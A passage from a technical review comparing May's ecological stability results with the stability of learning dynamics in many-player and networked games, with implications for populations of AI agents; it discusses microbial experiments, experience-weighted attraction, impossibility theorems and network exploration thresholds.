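These values assume large pools, so they are rough for six species.

The boundary between stable and fluctuating communities is more gradual in the laboratory. In *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) built 17 communities from different sets of 20 species and gave them extra glucose and urea to strengthen their interactions. Eight fluctuated and nine settled. With few nutrients, none fluctuated. The fluctuating communities kept about twice as many species as the stable ones, much as the simulations of linked patches suggest. New species also invaded them more easily, succeeding in 8 of 61 attempts, against 1 of 60 in the stable communities.

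Hu and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to cycles or chaos driven by interactions, because the populations were too large for chance births and deaths to matter much. Their experiment did not distinguish cycles from chaos. They also classified communities by how much total biomass varied over only three days, so it is hard to rule out that some communities were still slowly settling.

*Transition from global stability to multiple attractors in microcosms* tested the other prediction, that one community can end up in several states. The experimenters grew about 100 communities from pools of 6, 12 or 24 species, usually starting each one from eight different mixtures. More than one stable state appeared in 44% of the 79 communities with many nutrients and in none of the nine with few. One six-species community reached a steady state from two starting mixtures and fluctuated from four others.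 Under a stricter criterion for calling two states the same, two of the nine low-nutrient communities appeared to have two states, but the contrast between nutrient levels remained.

These experiments support some of May's premises but not others. They support modelling the species pool with random interactions, since the number of species and the statistics of their interactions predicted the phases without information on which species harmed which. They also suggest that interactions did not weaken much as species were added, because adding species at a fixed nutrient level moved communities towards instability. They are evidence against treating membership as fixed, and against using linear equations, which cannot reproduce the bounded fluctuations observed.

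The experiments provide less evidence about the type of interaction. Competition dominated in these communities, so the experiments did not test the effect of pairing that Allesina and Tang derived. The MIT News claim that only the strength of interactions matters, not their type, therefore goes beyond what was tested. Adding nutrients also probably raised both the mean and the spread of the interactions, so the separate contribution of each is unknown.

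Timescales may limit how far the results extend. In Quanta Magazine's *The Ecosystem Dynamics That Can Make or Break an Invasion* (2025), the ecologist Jonathan Levine doubts that rapid fluctuations matter much in forests or grasslands, where individual plants can live for decades, but he thinks they could matter for insects and plankton. Software agents that react within seconds are more like plankton in this respect.

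More seriously, some of the alternative states had a simpler cause than random complexity. *Transition from global stability to multiple attractors in microcosms* reports two clusters of communities, one acidic with low biomass and the other alkaline with high biomass. All the species in a community affected the acidity and responded to it, so this one shared variable could push the whole community into either state. Nutrients strengthen both this feedback and the competition between pairs of species. Part of the transition that resembles May's could therefore come from feedback through the shared environment, which a matrix of independent random effects does not describe.

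## Why learning players may never settle, and why more players make it worse

Ecological models specify directly how strongly one species affects another. In a game, one player's influence on another depends on the payoffs and on how the players learn, so a theory of instability has to start from a learning rule.

### Learning from scores

Much of the work on this question uses experience-weighted attraction, a rule that the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho proposed as a description of how people learn in experiments. In the version that matters here, each player does two things every round:

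1. It updates a score Q for each of its actions. It shrinks the old score by a fraction α, then adds the payoff that the action would have earned on average against the other players' current strategies: Qᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + payoffᵢ(t).
2. It turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of action i is e^(βQᵢ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the player's actions.

The rate of forgetting, α, ranges from 0, where all past rounds count equally, to 1, where only the latest round counts. When the intensity of choice, β, is 0, the player ignores the scores and chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost always takes the action with the top score.

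Suppose the opponents never change, and action A earns 1 per round while B earns nothing. A's score climbs until forgetting cancels the new payoff, which happens at 1/α. With α = β = 0.1, the score levels off at 10, so A becomes e^1 ≈ 2.7 times as likely as B, and the player chooses it 73% of the time. With α = 0.01 and β unchanged, the score reaches 100, and A becomes about 22,000 times as likely. In the long run only the ratio α/β matters, and it is the exploration rate. When it is high, players keep choosing actions that look worse.

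When the opponent learns too, play may never settle. In Matching Pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, the players are in equilibrium when both choose heads half the time. If they update simultaneously, each round multiplies a small bias by √((1 − α)² + β²) and rotates it from one player to the other. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the factor is 0.95 and the bias dies out. With β = 0.6, the factor is 1.08, so the bias grows and the players end up circling the equilibrium.

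Part of this instability comes from overshooting in discrete rounds. To remove it, theorists let α and β shrink together while keeping their ratio fixed, which gives a rule in continuous time:

xᵢ'/xᵢ = payoffᵢ − (α/β) ln xᵢ − c

Here xᵢ is the probability of action i, and c keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The middle term is a form of self-regulation. It makes rare actions more likely and common ones less likely, which pulls all the probabilities toward equality. In Matching Pennies, play settles for any α above zero. At α = 0 the middle term vanishes, the rule becomes the replicator dynamics, and the players' probabilities cycle forever.

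Sanders and colleagues note that damped play settles at a Nash equilibrium only in the limit where α goes to zero. Players who forget may settle, but somewhat away from the strategies that would be best for them.

### Two players with many actions

The behaviour in Matching Pennies might be unusual. To find out what is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random two-player games with 50 actions per player. They drew each game's payoffs from a bell curve and held them fixed while the players learned.

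The main property they varied was Γ (gamma), the correlation between the two players' payoffs for the same pair of actions. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, so one player wins what the other loses. At Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and at Γ = 1 they are identical.

Galla and Farmer simulated games with Γ between −1 (zero-sum) and 0 (unrelated payoffs). Play usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. When payoffs were closer to unrelated and memories were long, the strategies went into limit cycles or chaos. According to Sanders and colleagues, the two-player model has many stable fixed points when payoffs are positively correlated and memories are long.

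The evidence for chaos is fairly direct because Galla and Farmer computed Lyapunov exponents. They also used the exponents to estimate the dimension of the motion, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe it. In the highest-dimensional cases, players would choose a given action often for a short burst, then with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The dimension was highest when Γ was about −0.6 and memory was very long, and they said they did not know why.

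Dimension matters because it affects whether a player can predict the motion and exploit it. If the motion is a cycle or low-dimensional chaos, a careful player can use similar moments in the past to predict what comes next. In high dimensions, similar moments are so rare that no reasonable amount of data is enough. Galla and Farmer conjectured that some games are therefore unlearnable by any method, but they simulated only one learning rule.

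They also used pooled data from earlier experiments to estimate α/β for people. The estimate, about 0.03, could put human learning in or near the chaotic region unless the game is close to zero-sum. It is weak evidence, because the ratio varied considerably between games and the experiments used games with only a few actions.

### From two players to many

Sanders and colleagues extended the model to p players. Each player's payoff depends on what all p players do, and for any outcome, the payoffs of two different players have correlation Γ/(p − 1). The minimum of Γ is still −1, where all the payoffs add up to zero, but the maximum is now p − 1, where everyone receives the same payoff.

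Under this definition, the meaning of competition changes with the number of players. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs are perfectly opposed, with a correlation of −1. With three players, the correlation between any two players' payoffs is only −0.5, and with 101 players it is only −0.01, because no player in a large group can be the exact opponent of everyone else.

Simulating such games quickly becomes impractical. If ten players have ten actions each, the computer needs 100 billion random payoffs to define a single game. Sanders and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a calculation for games in which the number of actions, N, is extremely large:

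1. With so many random payoffs, all actions are statistically alike, so it is enough to follow one representative action. Let x be its probability divided by the average probability, so that x = 1 is an equal share.
2. Three things change x: forgetting, a random push from the other players' strategies, and an echo of the action's own past changes, which returns through the other players' reactions. The echo is proportional to Γ.
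3. The size of the random push has to match the strategies that produce it. If q is the average of x², a measure of how uneven the strategies are, the push has variance q^(p−1), with one factor of q for each other player.
4. Assume that x has settled, add a small disturbance, and check whether it stays small.

This is a mean-field theory, and at Γ = 0 it becomes simple because the echo disappears. At rest, ln x then follows a bell curve with variance q^(p−1)/(α/β)². Since x averages 1, this variance must also equal ln q:

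ln q = q^(p−1)/(α/β)²

A small disturbance dies out if

(p − 1) q^(p−1)/(α/β)² < 1

The factor p − 1 appears because each of the other players passes on its own disturbance. These disturbances are independent, so their variances add.

To combine the two conditions, let y = (p − 1) ln q. The first one becomes ye^(−y) = (p − 1)/(α/β)², and the second becomes y < 1. But ye^(−y) is never larger than 1/e, the value it reaches at y = 1. A stable fixed point therefore exists only if

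α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e ≈ 2.718. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 3.30 for five, 4.95 for ten and 16.5 for 101. If α/β is 5, for example, ten players can settle but eleven cannot.

The calculation also gives the players' strategies at the threshold, where q = e^(1/(p−1)). With two players, each player chooses some actions much more often than others. With 101 players, the probability of each action typically differs from an equal share by only about 10%, so a large group in this model can settle only if its members hardly act on what they have learned.

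For negative Γ, the boundary has to come from solving the equations numerically. With two players in a zero-sum game, any forgetting at all is enough for stability. With three or more, the exploration rate must exceed some positive value, and as p grows the boundary approaches √(e(p − 1)) for every Γ between −1 and 0. This makes sense given how weakly opposed any two players are in a large zero-sum game. (One figure caption in the paper has the boundary moving the other way, which contradicts its text and equations.)

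The method breaks down for positive Γ, so the evidence there comes from simulations. Sanders and colleagues rarely saw chaos in these games, although limit cycles were common when the correlation was weak. With stronger correlation and long memories, play settled at one of many fixed points, depending on where it started. They also count this dependence on the starting point as "complex dynamics", and the range of parameters that produces it also grows with p. So for agents with largely shared goals, the model predicts that adding players makes the outcome harder to foresee, but it does not predict that the players will keep changing their strategies.

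### How far the simulations go

Sanders and colleagues simulated games with two, three, four and five players, using 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions respectively. For each combination of Γ and α, they ran the game from 500 random starting points and recorded how often it reached a fixed point. The unstable region grew with each added player, as the theory predicts.

The results matched the predicted boundary well for two players but less well for five, where play often settled even though the theory predicted it would not. This is probably because the theory assumes infinitely many actions and the players had only four. In separate two-player runs, the unstable region grew with the number of actions and began to level off at around 50 actions.

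The transition can be sharp. In one set of examples with three players, 20 actions, Γ = −0.5 and β = 0.05, play settled quickly at α = 0.1, but went into a limit cycle at α = 0.038 and into low-dimensional chaos at α = 0.037. At α = 0.01 the chaos was high-dimensional, and the probability of a single action could vary by a factor of 10²⁰.

Sanders and colleagues stopped each run after 500,000 steps and counted it as chaotic if it had reached neither a fixed point nor a cycle. Some runs look chaotic for a very long time and then suddenly settle, so this rule will misclassify a few. They report that Lyapunov exponents confirmed chaos in most of the unstable region for negative Γ, but they don't give the numbers.

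No simulation had more than five players, so the claim that chaos becomes the norm in games with many players rests on the calculation. Hammond and colleagues later applied that claim to AI.

### The role of rescaling

The effect of adding players depends heavily on an assumption in the calculation. Suppose each player has ten actions and chooses among them about equally, and single payoffs have a spread of 1. Against one opponent, the expected payoff of an action is an average of 10 random payoffs, so its spread is about 0.32. Against four opponents, it is an average of 10,000 payoffs, and the spread falls to 0.01. The expected payoffs of different actions therefore become more similar as players join.

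To compensate, Sanders and colleagues multiply β by √(N^(p−1)), the factor by which the payoff differences shrink, because otherwise players would choose almost at random and there would be no learning to study. But this makes their players more sensitive to payoffs as the group grows.

If we undo the rescaling and keep both β and the size of the payoffs fixed, the threshold becomes

α/β > √(e(p − 1)/N^(p−1))

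which falls as players are added. With ten actions, it drops from 0.52 for two players to 0.033 for five and about 0.00016 for ten. These values are rough, because the theory assumes many more actions than ten, but the direction is clear. At a fixed α/β of 0.1, two players would be unstable and five would be stable.

Whether more players make learning less stable therefore depends on how agents respond to small differences in payoff. An agent that always switches to the best-scoring option, even when its lead is tiny, will keep reacting in a large group. Training methods that normalise rewards could have a similar effect. An agent that ignores small differences would react less as the group grows. May's argument depends on a similar premise, that interaction strengths stay the same as parts are added.

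### Two square-root laws

May's condition and the one for learning players look alike when written side by side:

- May: d > σ√(nC)
- Sanders and colleagues, at Γ = 0: α/β > √e × √(p − 1)

Both conditions have damping on the left and random influence on the right. The square root arises for the same reason in both, and both imply that doubling the damping allows about four times as many interacting parts.

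May's n, however, is the number of quantities in the system. A game with p players who each have N actions has p(N − 1) independent probabilities, but only p appears in the threshold. Once β has been rescaled, doubling N does not change the threshold if N is already very large.

The factor √e comes from the fixed point, which May assumes. In the game, the payoffs and the learning rule determine the fixed point. As players explore less, it moves toward more uneven strategies, which strengthens the random pushes. If the strategies stayed even, q would be 1 and the threshold would be √(p − 1), without the extra 65%.

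Opposition between the parts also helps stabilize both systems, but in zero-sum games this effect weakens as players join. In May's model, a correlation of −0.5 between the effects two parts have on each other quadruples the number of parts the system can have before it becomes unstable, and this factor doesn't depend on the system's size. In a zero-sum game with p players, the correlation between two players' payoffs is −1/(p − 1), which approaches zero as p grows.

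Finally, an unstable game must end up in bounded motion, such as a cycle or chaos, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1. The variables in May's linear equations can instead grow without limit.

### Networks, structure and the number of actions

In the model, every player's action affects every other player's payoff. If each payoff depended on only k other players, k would probably replace p − 1 in the formula, and adding players without increasing k would change little.

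It also assumes that payoffs have no structure. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, applied the same learning rule to every type of game with two players and two actions, and found that structure strongly affects whether play settles. Play fails to settle when the players both adapt quickly and face a game with a cycle of best responses. In Matching Pennies, for instance, one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always gains by switching. Play converged in games without such a cycle, including those where both players want to coordinate.

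Some of these small games were chaotic, so instability doesn't require many actions, but having many actions seems to make it typical. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) counted best-response cycles in random two-player games and found that they become dominant as games get more complicated and more competitive. The presence of cycles predicted failure to converge for six learning algorithms, so the result is not specific to experience-weighted attraction.

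Real games are not drawn at random, though. Someone who designs a market or a task for AI agents chooses the payoffs and can try to avoid best-response cycles. This may not be enough if the agents learn too fast. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example in which raising the learning rates turned convergence into instability or chaos.

Players' reasoning about each other can drive a cycle rather than end it. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had groups of people play a many-player version of rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The players reasoned about two steps ahead, and this reasoning drove the groups into regular cycles.

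### When more players help

The most serious challenge to the claim that more players make things worse comes from a different learning rule, best response with inertia. In each round, each player switches with some probability to its best response to what the others did last time, and otherwise repeats its previous action. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large random games with a pure equilibrium, where every player sticks to a single action, this rule almost always reaches an equilibrium.

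Their proof treats the game as a map. Each point is a combination of actions, one per player, and an arrow leads from one point to another if a single player would make that change as a best response. A pure equilibrium is a point with no arrows leading out. Johnston and colleagues call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and every such equilibrium can be reached by following arrows from any point that is not one. Because players move at random times, play can follow any route on the map, so in a connected game it eventually reaches a pure equilibrium and stays there.

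Games with more players are more likely to be connected. Among random games that have a pure equilibrium and very many actions, almost no two-player games are connected, compared with about 98.7% of three-player games and about 99.998% of four-player games. As the number of players grows, the share that are connected approaches 100%, whatever the number of actions.

An earlier paper, *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023), proves that games without any best-response cycle become extremely rare as players are added. A typical game with many players has both cycles and ways out of them, so whether the players settle depends largely on whether they ever take one of those ways out.

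Whether play settles can depend on the order in which players move. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) compares two versions of best-response play. When players take turns in a fixed order, the share of games that converge to a pure equilibrium goes to zero as games get larger. When the order is random, play converges in almost all large games that have a pure equilibrium. *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* (Wiese and Heinrich, 2021) likewise finds that when players best-respond one after another, convergent games become vanishingly rare as players or actions are added.

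This suggests that randomness can stabilise a population, whereas Sanders and colleagues expected noise to generally make complex dynamics more common. The two views concern different kinds of noise. Best responders with inertia stop moving once they reach a pure equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing strategy, but players who learn from a random sample of payoffs keep receiving new shocks even there.

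The convergence result applies only to games that have a pure equilibrium, which are about 63% of large random games. Johnston and colleagues also do not address how long convergence takes. Twenty players with two actions each have more than a million combinations of actions, and a population that would take a million rounds to settle is unsettled for most practical purposes.

### Two impossibility theorems

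Results about random games describe what typically happens, while two theorems address whether any learning rule could guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no uncoupled learning rule converges to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player may use its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not the other players' payoffs. Most learning rules are uncoupled, including experience-weighted attraction.

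One of their proofs uses three players in a ring. Each has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. In the basic version, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each action half the time. Suppose some uncoupled rule always converged:

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly. In the new equilibrium, players 2 and 3 still choose each action half the time, but player 1 uses a slightly different probability, y.
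2. The rule must come to rest at this new equilibrium, so player 1 does not move when it plays y and the others play one half.
3. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed. Under an uncoupled rule, it must therefore also stand still at y in the basic game. Since this is true of every y close to one half, nothing pulls player 1 back to one half.
4. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3, so every entry on the diagonal of the Jacobian is zero. The eigenvalues then add up to zero and cannot all have negative real parts, which contradicts the assumption that the equilibrium is stable.

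In May's terms, players that must find the equilibrium in every nearby game have no self-regulation. Experience-weighted attraction avoids this problem because it doesn't have to reach the exact equilibrium. With enough forgetting, it can settle in all these games, though in most of them slightly off the equilibrium.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time, and requires that small disturbances near the equilibrium die out exponentially. It allows convergence in special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games. It also allows rules that stay near equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving, and rules that reach a correlated equilibrium, a weaker solution in which the players' choices may depend on a shared signal. Hart and Mas-Colell later extended the impossibility result to random rules that remember only the last round. Johnston and colleagues' convergence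 result does not contradict this, because their rule may fail in a small share of games.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the condition that rules be uncoupled, so players may know everything about one another's payoffs. They require only that the rule be deterministic and continuous, and that it never move away from a Nash equilibrium. They show that for some games no such rule converges.

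In the example, two players have three actions each, and the equilibria form a closed loop. If every path led steadily down to the loop, the learning rule would continuously shrink the space of strategies into a thin ring around it. That is impossible because the space has no hole and the ring does.

Here, a learning rule "converges" only if some quantity falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. Milionis and colleagues discuss a rule that has no such quantity, even though every path ends at an equilibrium. Under that rule, arbitrarily small nudges can repeatedly carry the players around a loop and back to where they started. The theorem therefore does not imply that the players must cycle or behave chaotically if left undisturbed.

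The example is also exceptional, since a tiny random change to the payoffs would normally break up the loop of equilibria. For every game without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that does converge, by computing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it. However, computing that equilibrium probably takes exponential time in large games. They extend the impossibility result to approximate equilibria in a non-negligible set of games, but only by assuming that players stay put at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not cover rules that involve randomness.

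Neither theorem covers the effect of adding players. The example of Milionis and colleagues has two players and the ring has three, so even the smallest groups lack a universal guarantee.

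## How the interaction network changes the effect of agent count

Sanders and colleagues assumed that every player's action affects every other player's payoff, but a trading program or shopping assistant usually deals with only some of the others. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) showed that on some networks, these limited interactions remove the effect of agent count.

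### Games played along links

In a network polymatrix game, each agent plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbours. It must use the same strategy in every game, and its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from those games.

In one matching game, two linked agents each earn ½ if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. If two of an agent's three neighbours choose A and the third chooses B, the agent earns 1 by choosing A and ½ by choosing B.

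The agents learn by Q-learning, which is nearly the same rule as experience-weighted attraction, except that α now multiplies the new payoff:

Qᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + α × payoffᵢ(t)

Each score therefore levels off at the payoff itself. The probability of action i is proportional to e^(Qᵢ/T), so the exploration rate is T instead of α/β.

If learning settles, it settles at a quantal response equilibrium, where each agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/T), given what the others do. If one of two actions earns 1 more than the other, the agent chooses it 73% of the time at T = 1, but only 52% of the time at T = 10. As T approaches zero, the quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

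We also need a measure of how closely neighbours' interests align. For each pair of actions on a link, we add the two agents' payoffs. The sums form a matrix, whose norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The measure is the largest norm on any link. It is 0 if every link carries a zero-sum game and 1 in the matching game.

### A guarantee without the number of agents

Suppose every link carries the same game. Hussain and colleagues prove that learning converges to a single quantal response equilibrium from any starting point if every agent has

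T > ½ × alignment × ρ

where ρ is the spectral radius of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 otherwise. The number of agents matters only through ρ. With 100 agents and an alignment of 1:

- **Ring.** Everyone has two neighbours, so ρ = 2 and T must exceed 1.
- **Star.** One hub is linked to 99 outer agents. A disturbance can grow 99-fold on its way from the hub to the outer agents and back, which is √99 per step. So ρ is about 9.95 and T must exceed about 5.
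- **Complete network.** Everyone is linked to everyone, so ρ = 99 and T must exceed 49.5.

With 1,000 agents, the requirement is still 1 on the ring but rises to about 16 on the star and 499.5 on the complete network.

Like Thorne's test for May's model, the proof has to limit only the shared part of the effects that neighbours have on each other. On one link, the shared part is at most half the alignment measure, and ρ limits how much the network can amplify it. Exploration provides damping of at least T.

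If different links carry different games, Hussain and colleagues replace ρ with the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) used the same replacement earlier. For the star, this raises the requirement from 5 to 49.5. That is stricter than necessary, because a block matrix cannot stretch a vector by more than the matrix of its blocks' norms can. The condition with ρ therefore still holds if we use the largest alignment on any link.

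Agents can also have different exploration rates. Another condition in the same paper compares each agent's exploration rate, T, with its number of neighbours times its influence bound, which is the most that one neighbour can change the payoff of any of the agent's actions. If all agents in the star have the same influence bound, the hub's minimum T is 99 times that of an outer agent.

### Zero-sum links

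If every link carries a zero-sum game, the alignment is 0, so any positive T is enough on any network with any number of agents.

This does not contradict Sanders and colleagues' finding that zero-sum games with three or more players need a certain minimum of exploration. In their large games, any two players are barely opposed, whereas on a network of two-player zero-sum games, each pair of neighbours stays fully opposed however many agents join.

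The guarantee does assume that agents adjust gradually. Put Matching Pennies on every link, with payoffs of 1 and −1, and let the agents update in rounds. Near the equilibrium, small biases then die out only if

T > μ√(α/(2 − α))

Here μ is the spectral radius of a matrix that has a 1 where an agent wants to match a neighbour, a −1 where it wants to differ, and a 0 where there is no link. With α = 0.1, T must exceed 0.23 for two agents and 2.3 for a star of 100 agents in which the hub wants to match everyone. If 50 agents who want to match are each linked to the same 50 who want to differ, T must exceed 11.5. So when agents act in rounds, the number of opponents affects the required T even in zero-sum games.

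### How much exploration is really needed

The conditions of Hussain and colleagues are sufficient but not necessary, so learning may settle at a much lower T than they require. For example, adding 10 to every payoff in the matching game raises the alignment measure from 1 to 41 but does not change the agents' incentives or how they learn.

Comparing the matching game with one in which two neighbours each earn ½ if their actions differ shows how large the gap can be. Both games have an alignment of 1 and an equilibrium in which every agent chooses each action half the time. Near this equilibrium, a small change in one agent's probability of choosing an action changes each neighbour's preferred probability by 1/(4T) times as much, in the same direction in the matching game and in the opposite direction in the other. The equilibrium is therefore stable in the matching game if 4T exceeds the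 largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, and in the other game if 4T exceeds the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue.

For 100 agents who adjust gradually, this gives:

| Network | T that guarantees convergence | T needed if agents want to match | T needed if agents want to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Star | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Complete | 49.5 | 24.75 | 0.25 |

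When agents want to match, the guarantee requires only twice as much exploration as is needed, and the amount needed grows with the number of neighbours. When agents want to differ, the complete network is the easiest to stabilise, although the guarantee requires the most exploration there. If the whole group drifts towards one action, every agent has a reason to move back. On a ring or star, neighbours can split into two groups that keep pushing each other towards opposite actions.

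When T is too low and agents adjust gradually, the group in both games settles into one of several patterns, such as everyone choosing the same action. Neither game produces cycles or chaos under these conditions. A population that fails the condition on T may therefore have several resting states rather than none.

In simulations of another game, with three agents, Hussain and colleagues found that learning entered a limit cycle at low exploration rates and reached a fixed point at higher ones. They also measured the lowest T at which learning settled from ten different starting points in two larger network games. This threshold did not change with agent count on a ring. It rose in proportion to agent count on a complete network and more slowly on a star.

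### Random payoffs

In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) studied when learning typically becomes unstable, rather than when it is guaranteed to converge. They gave every agent the same number of neighbours, k, and drew the payoffs on each link at random, with the correlation between the two agents' payoffs ranging from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated). Using the same kind of mean-field theory as Sanders and colleagues, they derived a condition for instability that depends on k but not on the total number of agents.

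For unrelated payoffs, their equations imply that learning can settle only if

T > √(ek)

This is the earlier formula for learning players, with k in place of p − 1. So 10,000 agents with nine neighbours each need no more exploration than ten agents who are all linked to one another.

The threshold grows with √k, whereas the guarantee grows with k on networks where every agent has k neighbours. This matches the difference between spread-driven and mean-driven instability in May's model, because identical matching games on every link can push all agents the same way.

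In the many-player games of Sanders and colleagues, payoff differences shrink as players join. Polymatrix games also avoid this problem, because the payoffs from separate neighbours add up. With ten actions, the spread of an action's expected payoff rises from 0.32 with one neighbour to about 0.63 with four. Extra neighbours are therefore destabilising even if agents' sensitivity to payoffs stays the same.

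Hussain and Belardinelli tested their theory on random games with 50 actions per agent. On rings, the T at which every game converged was the same for all the group sizes they tried, but on complete networks it rose with the number of agents. More games failed to converge than the theory predicted. Hussain and Belardinelli attribute this to slow convergence, since a run that needs more than 75,000 steps to settle looks the same as one that never settles. In a separate example with 50 agents playing a variant of rock-paper-scissors, a T of about 0.3 was enough for convergence on a ring, while the complete network needed a much larger T.

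### Random networks and communities

Someone who deploys agents may not be able to choose every link, but can often control how many links there are. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, studied networks of n agents in which each pair is linked with probability p. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the spectral radius is no larger than

(n − 1)p + √(2(n − 1)p(1 − p) ln(2n/ε)) + ⅔ ln(2n/ε)

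The first term in the formula is the expected number of neighbours. With 200 agents and p = 0.05, each agent has about ten neighbours, and the formula gives an upper limit of about 31 on the spectral radius at 99% confidence. The spectral radius is typically closer to 11. On a complete network with the same number of agents, it would be 199.

The formula matters mainly because it shows how the limit grows with the number of agents. If p, the probability that two agents interact, falls so that each agent keeps ten neighbours on average, the limit for a million agents is only about 42. If p stays at 0.05, each agent has about 50,000 neighbours and the limit is correspondingly higher.

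To turn this into a condition on T, Leonte and colleagues use a lemma without the factor of one half, so it demands twice as much exploration as the condition above. Their proof loses the factor because it allows the two roles in a game to fall either way round on each link. The argument about blocks keeps the half in this case too, so all the guarantees worked out here use the version with it. (Their main theorems also leave out the alignment measure, which is safe only if alignment is small enough.)

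The main experiments simulated up to 200 agents. In one game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors with small payoffs for ties, learning settled at T below 2 with more than 150 agents when p was 0.05, but could fail to settle with as few as 25 when p was 0.75. Each agent had about 7 neighbours in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one, which fits the theory. The pattern also held in a game whose payoffs differed from link to link.

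The rock-paper-scissors variant probably needed much of its exploration because these simulations ran in rounds, with α = 0.1. The variant's alignment is 0.2, so the guarantee for gradual adjustment holds when T > 0.1ρ. Linearising the round-by-round rule near the equilibrium gives a higher threshold of about 0.15ρ.

Leonte and colleagues contrast their results for 200 agents with those of Sanders and colleagues, who reported a failure to converge with as few as five fully connected players. This contrast overstates the network's effect, because the two sets of simulations also used different games and payoff scales. Comparing sparse and dense networks within the same game gives better evidence.

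Leonte and colleagues also divided agents into communities, with one probability of a link inside a community and another between communities. The community whose agents have the most expected neighbours determines the guarantee for the whole population. In 1,024 simulations with 200 agents in five communities, strategies in the sparser communities varied less by the end of the run. They therefore suggest giving communities different exploration rates, so that agents in sparse communities don't have to explore as much as those in dense ones.

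Links between communities limit how much this can help. If the five communities are the same size and 10% of the possible links between them exist, every agent has about 16 neighbours outside its own community, no matter how sparse that community is.

### The cost of exploring more

Exploration stabilises learning by making agents respond less to payoffs, so play settles further from a Nash equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues calculate exactly how much an agent at a quantal response equilibrium could gain by switching to its best action. The gain is T times the sum of the logarithm of the agent's highest action probability and the entropy of its strategy (−Σ x ln x). With two actions, it is at most about 0.28T.

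On the complete network of 100 agents, where the guarantee requires T = 49.5, an agent could give up as much as 13.8 in total payoff, compared with 0.28 on the ring. The maximum loss per game is 0.14 in both cases, because an agent plays 99 games on the complete network and two on the ring.

The star is worse if every agent has the same T. In the matching game at T = 5, an outer agent whose hub always chooses A will choose A only 52.5% of the time. It nearly ignores its only neighbour because T is set high enough to keep the hub stable.

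Hussain and colleagues propose a way to reduce exploration while keeping learning stable. A central coordinator starts with enough exploration for learning to settle, then repeatedly lowers the exploration rate T of whichever agent has the most to gain from switching strategies, and stops when learning no longer settles. They report that this brought play closer to a Nash equilibrium in tests on 500 random games with 15 agents on a ring. The procedure requires someone who can observe and adjust all the agents, which may be unrealistic when the agents have different owners.

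### When the complete network is the most stable

Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, reaches the opposite ranking of networks. The paper models a company's AI models that keep adapting and influence one another, for example through shared training data. Let wₖ be a summary of how far model k has drifted from its approved state. Leaving out noise and a shared target, the equation is

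wₖ' = −d wₖ − γ × (weighted average of the neighbours' w)

where d is the damping and γ the strength of the coupling. With five agents and d = 0.1, the system is stable up to γ = 0.40 on a complete network, 0.124 on a ring and 0.10 on a star. The complete network therefore tolerates four times the coupling of the star.

This model differs from the matching game in two ways. Each agent responds to an average of its neighbours, so its total input doesn't grow with their number. The minus sign also means that agents move against their neighbours instead of following them. We can separate the two by working out the largest stable γ for each combination:

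| How five agents respond to neighbours | Complete | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sum | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Follow the average | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Move against the sum | 0.10 | 0.062 | 0.05 |
| Move against the average | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.10 |

Averaging alone makes the three networks equally stable. Changing the sign alone makes the complete network the most stable, for the same reason as in the game where agents want to differ. Adding averaging widens its lead, because each agent in the complete network divides its response among four neighbours.

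In the last case, adding agents makes a complete network more stable. Its limit is d(n − 1), which is 0.4 for five agents and 9.9 for a hundred. The ring has a slightly higher limit than the star because it has an odd number of agents, which can't be divided into two alternating groups. A ring of six has the same limit as a star, 0.10.

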